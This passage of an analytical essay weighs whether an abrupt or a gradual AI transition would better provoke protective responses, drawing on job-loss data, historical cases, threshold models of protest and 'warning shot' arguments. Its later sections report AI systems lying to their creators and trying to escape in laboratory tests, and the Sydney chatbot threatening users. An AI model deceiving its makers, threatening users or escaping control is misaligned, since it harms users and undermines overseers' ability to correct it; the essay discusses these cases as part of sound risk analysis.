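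A harm can also be so large that the remedy doesn't make up for it. In the bicycle example, cycling is faster than walking, but a ten-mile ride still takes 40 minutes, twice as long as the longest walk. Even if a severe shock produced a much better response, people could still end up worse off than after a mild one.

### Thresholds and small steps

Researchers may examine a sudden danger more carefully than a gradual one. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Scientists also checked whether the large particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could create something that would destroy the Earth. In both cases, they knew which project posed the danger and when the danger would begin, so they knew what to check and by when.

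A gradual takeoff may never produce a moment alarming enough to provoke a protective response. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, and the last was harmless, researchers could see little reason to stop for a thorough review. Each harmless step would also make people who warned of disaster look more alarmist. Meanwhile, businesses would come to depend on AI, making it more expensive to stop. If each of fifty steps carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%, although no single step would look especially dangerous.

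The two historical examples give little support to the argument. Both reviews concluded that the danger was negligible and both projects went ahead, so we don't know whether anyone would have stopped them if the answer had been less clear. A recognisable threshold prompted the reviews, and a fast takeoff might lack one. A company could train a dangerous model without anybody knowing beforehand that it was the one to check.

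Governments could also create thresholds in a gradual takeoff. They could require a full safety review whenever a company used ten times as much computing power as it had for its last reviewed model. This would trigger reviews at definite points even if the danger grew gradually.

Even the writer who compared takeoff with the atomic test and the collider concluded that a slow takeoff was probably safer on the whole, because it allows more time to catch problems and stop dangerous projects. But institutions can use that time only if they are competent and paying attention, and the writer thought humanity's record on this was mixed.

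### Losing the means to respond

People could also lose the power to respond, even if they still wanted to. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors set out the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as AI replaces them. The loss would result from decisions that each make sense to the people making them, and would not require any AI system to seize power.

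The process might begin with companies replacing workers because AI is cheaper. Workers can win concessions by striking because their employers need them, so they lose that power as AI takes over their work. Governments that used to get most of their revenue from taxing wages could come to rely on taxing AI companies, and would then have less reason to care whether voters were prosperous. If AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials, a government would need fewer people's cooperation to stay in power. Culture could change at the same time. People who got most of their news and entertainment from AI systems might find it harder to agree on what had gone wrong, or to find others who felt the same way.

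Each loss would make the next one harder to resist. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would be reluctant to restrict them, and people with no bargaining power couldn't force it to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which criticizes such accounts, describes them as predicting an effectively irreversible process in which institutions gradually stop serving human interests. By the time most people wanted to reverse it, they might be unable to.

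The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger that she calls accumulative risk. She contrasts it with decisive risk, meaning a single abrupt catastrophe such as an AI takeover. In her scenario, AI causes many lesser harms that interact, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. A country might survive any one of these harms, but together they could weaken it so much that a further shock caused irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack that might cut off a healthy country's electricity for a week could start a much longer crisis in a country where people no longer believed official warnings and the government had run out of money.

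These accounts give a better reason than the frog story to prefer an abrupt transition. An early shock could alarm people while they still had jobs and could strike, and while governments still depended on their votes. A late shock might alarm them just as much, but by then they could do nothing about it.

But an abrupt transition could also take away people's means of responding. The power to strike depends mainly on how many workers employers still need, and that number would be the same in the two imagined countries once the losses are over, with 144 million jobs left in each. If AI replaced most workers within a year, they would lose their bargaining power before they had time to organise.

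### Why people might resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual change portray people as too passive. He objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include positive feedback, in which one harm makes another worse, but leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it. For example, layoffs could lead to strikes, which could lead to restrictions on AI.

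Jedlička gives several reasons to expect such a reaction. When people think someone is taking away a freedom, they feel motivated to restore it, which psychologists call "reactance". People might react this way to an AI system that monitored them or told them what to do. They can also organise, as English textile workers did in the Luddite revolt and Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike, when they demanded protection from AI. He points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier groups of displaced workers.

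People also react to what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, Jedlička argues, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it.

Jedlička therefore proposes the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development beyond which society would change profoundly. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect the technological one. It could come first, and could even prevent the technological singularity if the reaction was strong enough to stop AI development. His idea suggests that abrupt action may not require abrupt hardship. Even if capability rose smoothly and jobs disappeared slowly, the public might turn against AI within a few months because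 of what it expected to happen next.

Resistance to AI would also meet opposition. People who worked for AI companies, or whose businesses depended on them, would have reasons to defend the technology, and people who had become attached to AI companions might too. Jedlička imagines these groups forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against a movement of people who had lost jobs or independence. He doesn't estimate which side would win.

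### How a long quiet period can end

Researchers who study collective action have a simple explanation for why upheavals can follow years of apparent calm. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person joins a riot or strike once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of fifty waits for fifty others.

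Suppose ten employees are all unhappy that their company is replacing staff with AI. One will protest alone. Two will each join once two colleagues are protesting. The other seven need, respectively, three, four and so on up to nine colleagues protesting before they join. The first employee protests, nobody follows, and the company concludes that everyone else is content.

Years later, one of the two employees with a threshold of two has a bad month and becomes willing to join a single colleague. Now two people are protesting, so the other employee with a threshold of two joins them. The next person then joins, and soon all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. If the employee who joined third had needed three colleagues instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two people.

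The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in 1989 to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People hide their opposition to a government when expressing it is dangerous, so even opponents don't know how many others agree with them. A small event can then reveal how widespread the opposition is. Moore and colleagues found a milder gap between what people feel and what they say. People in their study still felt worse in extreme temperatures after they had stopped commenting on them, though they had no need to hide their opinions about the weather.

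Under threshold models, public calm during a gradual transition doesn't prove that no response will come. But the models don't show that gradual change is as likely to provoke a response as a shock. A wave of layoffs could lower everyone's threshold at once, making a chain reaction more likely. Slow losses could have the same effect if grievances accumulated. But if people got used to each loss before the next one arrived, their thresholds might rise again and the protest might never spread. Nobody knows which would happen with AI.

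Jedlička accepts that the reaction might take years or decades to develop, and that events could follow the gradual disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest broke out without apparent warning. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting their mistakes does not guarantee that they will do so with AI, and that people could permanently lose control even if they lived peacefully with AI.

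Even with these concessions, much of the danger remains. An uprising in the fourteenth year of a transition wouldn't help if people had already lost the means to change anything by the tenth. Angry people might also break machines or elect a government that promised to punish AI companies, while doing nothing about the systems most likely to escape control.

### Ozone, tobacco and leaded petrol

Societies have responded to some gradual harms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. There had been no disaster, and the warning was based mostly on chemistry and calculation. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed on a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March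 1985.

Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third, a loss that soon became known as the ozone hole. The discovery was sudden, though the loss had been under way for years. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs. The discovery probably did more to strengthen the response than to start it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on global models and didn't take up the Antarctic findings, which scientists had not yet explained. The discovery may still have increased public pressure. By 1990 scientists had linked the hole to CFCs, and governments had agreed to phase out the main ones completely.

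The United States acted against smoking without a shock like the discovery of the ozone hole. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, issued a report on smoking. It only reviewed existing research, but it made front-page news and brought wide public attention to a slow harm. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets the following year and later banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s, but millions of people died from smoking during those decades.

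Leaded petrol is a harder case for both sides because a sudden disaster came early. In 1924, a year after leaded petrol went on sale, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The disaster drew attention to the poisoning of factory workers, which companies could reduce with better ventilation and equipment, but it did much less to protect the public from years of breathing small amounts of lead.

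The lasting response began about half a century later. New American cars in the 1970s had catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins them, so regulators had a reason to require unleaded petrol even before everyone agreed about lead's effects on health. Meanwhile, evidence accumulated that low levels of lead harmed children's intelligence. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. No sudden discovery was the main cause of this change, and the quick response to the one sudden disaster had failed.

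All three cases contradict the claim that gradual change goes unanswered, but people remember them because they were successes. Including climate change and antibiotic resistance would make the record look worse. It also helped that people could replace CFCs and lead without giving up refrigerators or cars, whereas a company that restricted its use of AI might lose business to a competitor that didn't. None of the three harms took away the public's power to respond, since smokers could still vote and scientists could still measure the ozone layer.

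The record supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which people respond to gradual harms but often too late. The fastest of these responses, to CFCs, took thirteen years from the first warning to a treaty that limited production. At that speed, a country going through a fifteen-year AI transition would respond two years before the transition ended.

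## Job losses, sudden and gradual

People who expect hardship from AI to provoke a protective response usually have unemployment in mind. Millions of workers have lost their jobs before, sometimes within weeks and sometimes over decades, so we can compare what governments did for them in each case.

Klein made the clearest recent statement of the claim in May 2026, when he wrote that AI displacing 8 million American workers might be harder to handle than AI displacing 80 million. He thinks mass unemployment is unlikely. He expects AI to take some jobs but not most, and he thinks the country is least prepared for that outcome.

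Klein argues that people find it easier to blame workers for losing their jobs when most others keep theirs. If 8 million of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States disappeared, one worker in twenty would be out of work. When a trucker loses her job and nineteen of her neighbours keep theirs, the neighbours can tell themselves that she chose the wrong trade or should have retrained. They would struggle to believe that about half the workforce. Klein thinks the country might act if every trucker lost their job. If unemployment among truckers only tripled, he expects the country to offer them a few months of unemployment insurance and some ineffective retraining, and then mostly ignore them.

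Research on attitudes to welfare supports the part of the argument about blame. In a study of Dutch public opinion published in 2000, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people cared most about whether the needy were responsible for their own need. But a harm doesn't have to be large for its victims to seem blameless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government paid about $7 billion on roughly 5,500 claims for deaths and injuries.

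Klein is also comparing how many people are out of work at once, not how fast they lost their jobs. His argument favours the one-year country over the fifteen-year one only because that number is higher there.

### Three American job losses

Klein's example of a total shock is the Covid-19 pandemic. Between February and April 2020, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, or one in seven, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to nearly 15%. In late March, Congress passed a relief package worth about $2.2 trillion. It sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, and extended those benefits to self-employed people, who normally get none. For a few months, most workers who qualified for ordinary unemployment benefits could collect more than they had earned in their jobs.

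Poverty fell as a result. By the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which accounts for taxes and benefits, 11.8% of Americans were in poverty in 2019, about 9% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021. Congress then let most of the extra help expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

Klein's example of a partial shock is competition from China. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their co-authors estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is about 15,000 a month, or 0.3% of the number of people who leave or lose a job in an ordinary month. The losses were concentrated in towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing, where they were devastating.

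Congress had already created a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it reached few of them. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, payments from the programme rose by 23 cents per resident. Total government benefits rose by about $58 per resident, while wages and salaries fell by about $550 per working-age adult.

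This gradual loss of jobs provoked a political response, but it came late and did little for the workers affected. Autor and his colleagues also estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. Donald Trump won all three, and in 2018 he imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, more than sixteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. A study of those tariffs found that they won votes for Republicans but did not detectably raise employment in the industries they protected. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

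In the recession that began in late 2007, which Klein doesn't discuss, employers cut about 8.7 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010, close to his figure of 8 million. Congress passed a stimulus law worth about $800 billion and extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states, up from the usual 26. Banks had helped cause the crisis, and in 2010 Congress also tightened their regulation. The official poverty rate still rose from 12.5% in 2007 to 15.1% in 2010.

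Employers cut about 11 million jobs a month in the pandemic, 350,000 a month in the recession and 15,000 a month because of Chinese imports. The government gave the most generous help in the fastest case and the least generous in the slowest. This somewhat supports the case for abruptness, but it comes from only three events, and the fastest losses were also the largest. The recession does suggest that a country can respond strongly to losing 8 million jobs if it loses them quickly.

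Covid is an especially favourable example because most people expected it to pass. In April 2020 nearly four in five unemployed Americans said their layoff was temporary, and by the middle of 2022 the country had as many jobs as before. The Covid payments show only that Congress will support displaced workers for a year or two, and workers displaced by AI might need support for decades.

The pandemic was also nobody's fault in the ordinary sense, and governments themselves ordered many businesses to close. AI, by contrast, has owners who profit from it. That could make the public angrier and more willing to restrict it, but it would also give rich companies a reason to oppose a protective response.

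Finally, the government could borrow cheaply because interest rates were close to zero. Its deficit in the 2020 fiscal year was about $3.1 trillion, or 15% of the economy. Paying $600 a week to 80 million people would cost about $2.5 trillion every year, and half the workforce would no longer be paying tax on wages. If AI made the economy much richer, the government could tax the companies that benefited, but it would have to succeed in collecting that tax year after year.

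### Slowing change as a form of protection

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that societies go through a "double movement". Governments and businesses extend markets into more of life, treating labour and land as goods to buy and sell, and the people this harms push back to protect themselves, with measures such as factory laws, trade unions and tariffs. Polanyi didn't think this pushback required a plan or a single great shock. In nineteenth-century Europe, governments with very different politics passed similar laws as they ran into similar problems. Britain, for instance, limited factory work through a series of laws passed over several decades.

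Polanyi also discussed speed. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords enclosed open fields and common land, often to graze sheep, and many of the people who had farmed there lost their living. The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs tried to stop them. Polanyi thought the Crown had slowed enclosure down, giving displaced people time to find other work, and that this had prevented a disaster. Historians had tended to regard the Crown's efforts as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. In his view the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction, and a government may be able to alter the rate even when it can't alter the direction.

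This is a problem for people who think an abrupt transition would be safer. If slowing a change is one of the main ways to protect people from it, they are giving up that protection at the start in the hope of provoking another kind. They could reply that a shock would persuade governments to slow whatever came next. That would help if the shock came early in the transition, but the one-year country's transition is over by December.

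Polanyi also thought that self-protection could be harmful. He saw the fascism of the 1930s as one way societies had reacted to the failure of the market economy, in which a frightened country could restore employment by giving up its democracy.

### Luddites, labourers and weavers

English workers reacted to machines well before the factory laws. In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began to break the frames that some employers used to make cheap goods at lower wages. They called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader, and the movement spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. The wool finishers had earlier asked Parliament to enforce old laws against certain machines, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, made frame-breaking punishable by death, and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

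In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and broke threshing machines, which separated grain from straw. Threshing by hand had been one of their main sources of winter work. Historians call these events the Swing Riots, after "Captain Swing", a name that appeared on threatening letters.

The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farms and farm equipment to work out which parishes had threshing machines, and found that riots were about twice as likely in those parishes. Farmers might have bought machines because they already had trouble with their workers, so the researchers also looked at whether the soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. Land suited to wheat had both more machines and more riots. Since local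 disputes don't change the soil, this is fairly good evidence that the machines contributed.

A Scottish engineer built the first successful threshing machine in the 1780s, and the labourers revolted after more than forty years of gradual change. This fits the threshold models of protest, in which a long quiet period can end suddenly. It counts against the idea that people passively accept a slow loss of work, though a bad harvest and low wages also contributed to the revolt.

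Courts tried nearly 2,000 people over the riots, hanged 19 and sent almost 500 to Australia. But the riots frightened people with more power. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the unrest elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to more middle-class men but not to farm labourers, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief harsher. The labourers did win some time. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that farmers were slow to bring back the threshing machines, which is the kind of delay that Polanyi valued.

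Britain's handloom weavers had less success. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites their decline as a case where technology destroyed work without creating enough new jobs for the same people. Their number in the cotton industry fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Parliament held inquiries in the 1830s and heard plenty of evidence of their poverty. A royal commission then mostly advised them to find other work.

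Few people in these groups could vote, unlike displaced workers today. Their history shows that gradual job loss can provoke people to act, but it is weaker evidence of how an elected government would respond.

### How steady progress can cause sudden layoffs

A country may not get to choose between sudden and gradual job losses, because steady improvements in AI could produce either. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. Its three authors work at Google DeepMind, but they write in a personal capacity and say the model isn't a forecast.

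The example is a small economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Every firm needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill limits its output. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse, so a team with three of each is far more productive than six coders. Firms also depend on coordination, which is how well their members work together as the firm grows. Running one copy of the AI costs one unit. In the part about job losses, one unit is also the lowest wage that people will accept.

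Jobs disappear gradually when people and AI work in the same firm. Imas and colleagues hold the AI's coordination steady and slowly raise its task skills from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm that starts with 4.58 human specialists (the model allows fractions) replaces them little by little, and none are left when the AI's skills reach about 3.3.

Jobs disappear suddenly when people and AI work in competing firms. This time the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination slowly improves. The best human team produces about 13.8 units per worker. By the formula in the paper, a firm of only AI copies produces about 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80, 13.7 when it is 0.85 and 14.1 when it is 0.86. Until coordination reaches about 0.85, the human teams are cheaper and all twelve specialists have jobs. Just after that point, the AI firms undercut the human teams and all twelve lose their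 jobs, even though the step from 0.85 to 0.86 makes the AI less than 3% more productive.

A government that tracked only employment would get no warning of these job losses. Tracking wages might give some warning, because any premium that specialists earn above the lowest wage they would accept is gone by the time they lose their jobs.

Real job losses would probably be less sudden than in the example, where the human teams are identical and so all fail together. Actual firms have different costs and customers, and some have licences that would be hard for an AI firm to get, so they would fail at different times. New firms also need time to win business. Even so, Tawil reports a similar worry among people who expect rapid displacement. They think competition from businesses built around AI could speed up layoffs.

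Imas and colleagues think today's AI is still fairly poor at coordination, which would help explain why it has had so little effect on employment. They cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to AI agents working together. If they are right, we can infer little from the calm job market about how much warning there would be before a large loss of jobs.

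In the model, capability rises slowly but its effects arrive suddenly, which is the situation most favourable to the argument that an abrupt transition is safer. However, the layoffs happen because AI systems get better at working together without people, which could also make them harder for people to control.

### When worry turns into backlash

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash against it. A backlash, in his sense, includes concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI.

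Hall calls the number arbitrary, but he bases it on estimates that a one-point rise in unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote. Two points would have changed the result in 2024, so politicians would have reason to pay attention. But those estimates come mostly from ordinary recessions, in which output and employment fall together. Hall is concerned with a boom in which AI makes some people very rich while others lose their jobs. He notes that the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered too.

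If the threshold is right, it strongly supports the case for abruptness. In the one-year country, 16 million people out of work at once would raise unemployment by more than nine percentage points. In the fifteen-year country, a peak of 1.1 million out of work would raise it by about 0.6 of a point. Unemployment there would rise by two points only if displaced workers took about three years, instead of one, to find new jobs.

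But the China shock is a reason to doubt the threshold. Chinese competition influenced the 2016 election when national unemployment was below 5% and had been falling for years. Hall himself cites research that voters judge the economy by what happens to people like them, so a loss that barely changes the national figures could still matter a lot in politics.

Unemployment is moving away from the threshold. It fell from 4.3% in March 2026, according to Klein, to 4% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). In a labour force of 170.5 million, a two-point rise would mean about 3.4 million more people out of work.

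Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The labour force was also about a million smaller than a year earlier. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could remove jobs without raising the unemployment rate much. There is little sign of that so far. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and economists mentioned retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons for the smaller workforce.

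AI is also creating some jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports an average gain of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, and attributes part of the improvement to data centre construction. Construction firms, which cut 4,000 jobs in 2025, had added 95,000 by October. These jobs might delay a backlash, and they give some workers a reason to oppose limits on AI.

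People have become more worried anyway. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and concern is rising among young adults, who fear for jobs (Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey in early October, half of respondents were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and 48% were very concerned about people being unable to find work, up from 29% in October 2022 (*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026).

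Worry has therefore grown without a shock, which counts against the idea that gradual change goes unnoticed. But other problems worry people more. In the Pew survey, 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices and 73% about the price of food and consumer goods. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken at the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

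Elected politicians had not gone much further than the public when Hall wrote. He found that most state bills on AI and work dealt with issues such as worker surveillance and automated hiring, and none dealt with mass displacement. If many people lose their jobs, he expects much harsher demands, including bans on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far higher taxes.

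### What the response would address

Politicians may want to act before they have anything useful to propose. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks unemployment is one of the few effects of advanced AI that mainstream politicians already understand. People know what it means to lose a job, and voters remember what happened to coal and factory towns. Loss of human control has no such precedent, so it is much harder to campaign on.

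Leicht judges proposals by whether a mainstream politician would happily introduce them as a bill tomorrow, and finds that existing ones fail. A universal basic income would replace lost wages, but it isn't popular and wouldn't restore the bargaining power people get from their work. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour could stop paying. Barriers to using AI would slow job losses for a while, but competitors elsewhere would keep automating. If no better ideas emerge, he expects politicians to relabel old ones. Supporters of tariffs, for example, might present them as a way to create jobs that AI can't do.

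Most of these policies would do nothing about loss of control. The Covid payments kept people out of poverty but didn't make another pandemic less likely, and payments to displaced workers likewise wouldn't make AI systems less dangerous. A ban on AI in law firms or call centres would protect their workers, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from using its newest model to build the next one.

Some responses to unemployment might also reduce the greater danger. A limit on new data centres could slow the training of more powerful systems, whatever its supporters' motives. A heavy tax on computing power could do the same, although it might also make the government dependent on revenue from AI. Breaking up the largest AI companies would leave each with less power, but it could create more competitors and make it harder for them to agree to slow down. Hall wants AI companies to share more data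 on how people use their systems and how that use affects jobs. He hopes this could eventually grow into continuous auditing of what happens inside the companies, which would help with both unemployment and the greater danger.

An angry public would probably not choose among these policies by their effect on loss of control. Voters who wanted their jobs back might support limits on data centres, while voters who wanted a share of the profits might prefer AI companies to grow as fast as possible. So a shock to employment could make it more likely that notice leads to action (premise 3), but not much more likely that the action addresses loss of control (premise 4).

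The timing may also be unhelpful. Leicht argues in a follow-up post that AI will affect jobs in two phases. At first, as with earlier kinds of automation, some people will lose their jobs and most of them will find others. Later, AI agents will be able to do so many kinds of work so cheaply that displaced people will have few other jobs to move to. He suspects the phases might be about five years apart.

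A shock in the first phase would leave time to prepare for the second. But Leicht expects most people to find new work in the first phase, and he fears politicians will then conclude that those who predicted worse were wrong. He therefore recommends ordinary help for displaced workers now, partly to keep politics calm enough for larger reforms later. A strategy of letting hardship provoke those reforms would depend on the government not providing this help.

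## Warning shots and the speed of takeoff

A wave of layoffs would show people that AI can take their jobs, but it might teach them little about the risk of losing control of AI. Some people who fear that loss expect a different kind of shock to alert the public. An AI system might deceive its makers, escape from a company's computers or help somebody start a pandemic while AI is still too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Such an event would protect people only if they noticed it and blamed AI, as premise 2 requires, and also took it as a sign that something worse could follow.

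### One event, several conclusions

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that people would take an AI incident as a warning. He argues that whether an event is a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. His example is Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released with its search engine Bing in 2023 and that threatened some of its users. Some people saw this as an early sign that companies couldn't control their AI. The executive in charge treated it as a bug to patch, and many users found it hilarious and shared jokes and songs about it.

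Gwern expects most early warnings to look like this, because the systems behind them will be incompetent. A small child who coldly threatens to kill a parent is funny because the child can't do it and because almost all children grow into adults who wouldn't want to, but nobody has the same assurance about what AI systems will want as they become more capable.

People can also draw opposite lessons from near misses. Military commanders came close to using nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War. One person concludes that the world was lucky, and another that the danger was exaggerated, since no city was destroyed. Gwern adds that investigators of industrial accidents usually find many earlier warnings, which staff had learned to ignore because nothing terrible had followed.

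Probability theory makes the objection more precise. Suppose an AI tries to copy itself out of a company's computers, and two observers agree that this is ten times as likely in a world where advanced AI will be hard to control as in one where it will be easy. If the first observer had put the chance that AI will be hard to control at 50%, they should raise that estimate to about 91%. If the second had put it at 1%, they should raise it only to about 9%. A third observer, who thinks the AI was imitating science fiction and would have done so in either world, has no reason to change their estimate.

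The objection is weaker when warnings repeat. By the same calculation, a second, independent event of the same kind should move the observer from 9% to about 50%. Repeated warnings can therefore persuade a sceptic who would dismiss any one of them, as long as the sceptic counts them as evidence. Gwern's argument is also mainly about near misses, but many people use "warning shot" for deadly disasters too, which are harder to dismiss.

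So far the near misses have had little effect. According to the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people argued around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the companion describes the response as a collective shrug. People found a reason to dismiss each case: the AI had tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, the test was contrived, or the AI might have been playing a role. Some of these excuses may be correct, which makes it harder to say which event should have been the warning.

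### Smoke in the waiting room

Yudkowsky offered a social explanation for this kind of inaction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017). His explanation relies on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, released white smoke through a wall vent, and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled.

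When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When they sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups (three of the eight), according to *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would do so 98% of the time. We would expect a group rate of 38% if each person's chance had fallen to about one in seven.

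Yudkowsky thinks people stay in the room to avoid embarrassment. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there is a reason to leave, knows that the others know it too, and so on. Nobody then looks foolish for walking out. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, and Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.

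In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there will be many signs of AGI approaching but no clear alarm. Even leading experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised one. People can also explain away each new achievement. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

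Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the experts agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from any detailed model of progress.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and describes an experiment in which participants kept filling in questionnaires while one rang. She thinks that fear of looking scared is part of a broader tendency to be less cautious when others are watching, and that the lack of an alarm for AI matters less than Yudkowsky claimed. If she is right, campaigners shouldn't wait for one perfect signal or despair at the lack of one.

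Bystanders do sometimes intervene. Skeptoid, a podcast, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A fight is easier to recognise than smoke of unknown origin, which may be why people behaved so differently. This suggests that an unmistakable harm from AI would get a much better response than an ambiguous one.

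It is less clear whether speed makes a harm unmistakable. The smoke in the experiment thickened gradually, and people in groups stayed even as it made them cough. But three-quarters of the people who faced the same smoke alone reported it. The difference came from the presence of other people, so a faster leak might not have helped much if everyone still looked calm.

Yudkowsky's essay is also about whether people will know that AGI is near, which is a different question from whether they will know that AI is dangerous. Fewer people would now be embarrassed to express concern, judging by the polls in the previous section. But people risk nothing by telling a pollster they are worried, while a politician who demanded a halt to AI development might still fear looking foolish.

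One reader of the essay suggested that people also obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Governments could practise too. They could agree, for example, that if an AI system copied itself to outside computers without permission, companies would stop training larger models until inspectors had investigated. This would also partly answer Gwern's objection, because governments would have drawn the conclusion before the event. It would work only if they wrote the rule clearly and followed it.

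### How speed changes the supply of warnings

Suppose there is a period in which AI systems can do serious harm but people can still stop them, and that these systems cause two alarming failures a year on average, at random times. If the period lasts five years, people should expect about ten warnings. If it lasts six months, they should expect one, with a 37% chance of getting none. If it lasts a month, that chance rises to about 85%. A jump in capability could skip the period and leave people with no warnings.

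By this calculation, a long takeoff is better. An early warning in a five-year takeoff also leaves several years to act, while one in a six-month takeoff leaves only a few months.

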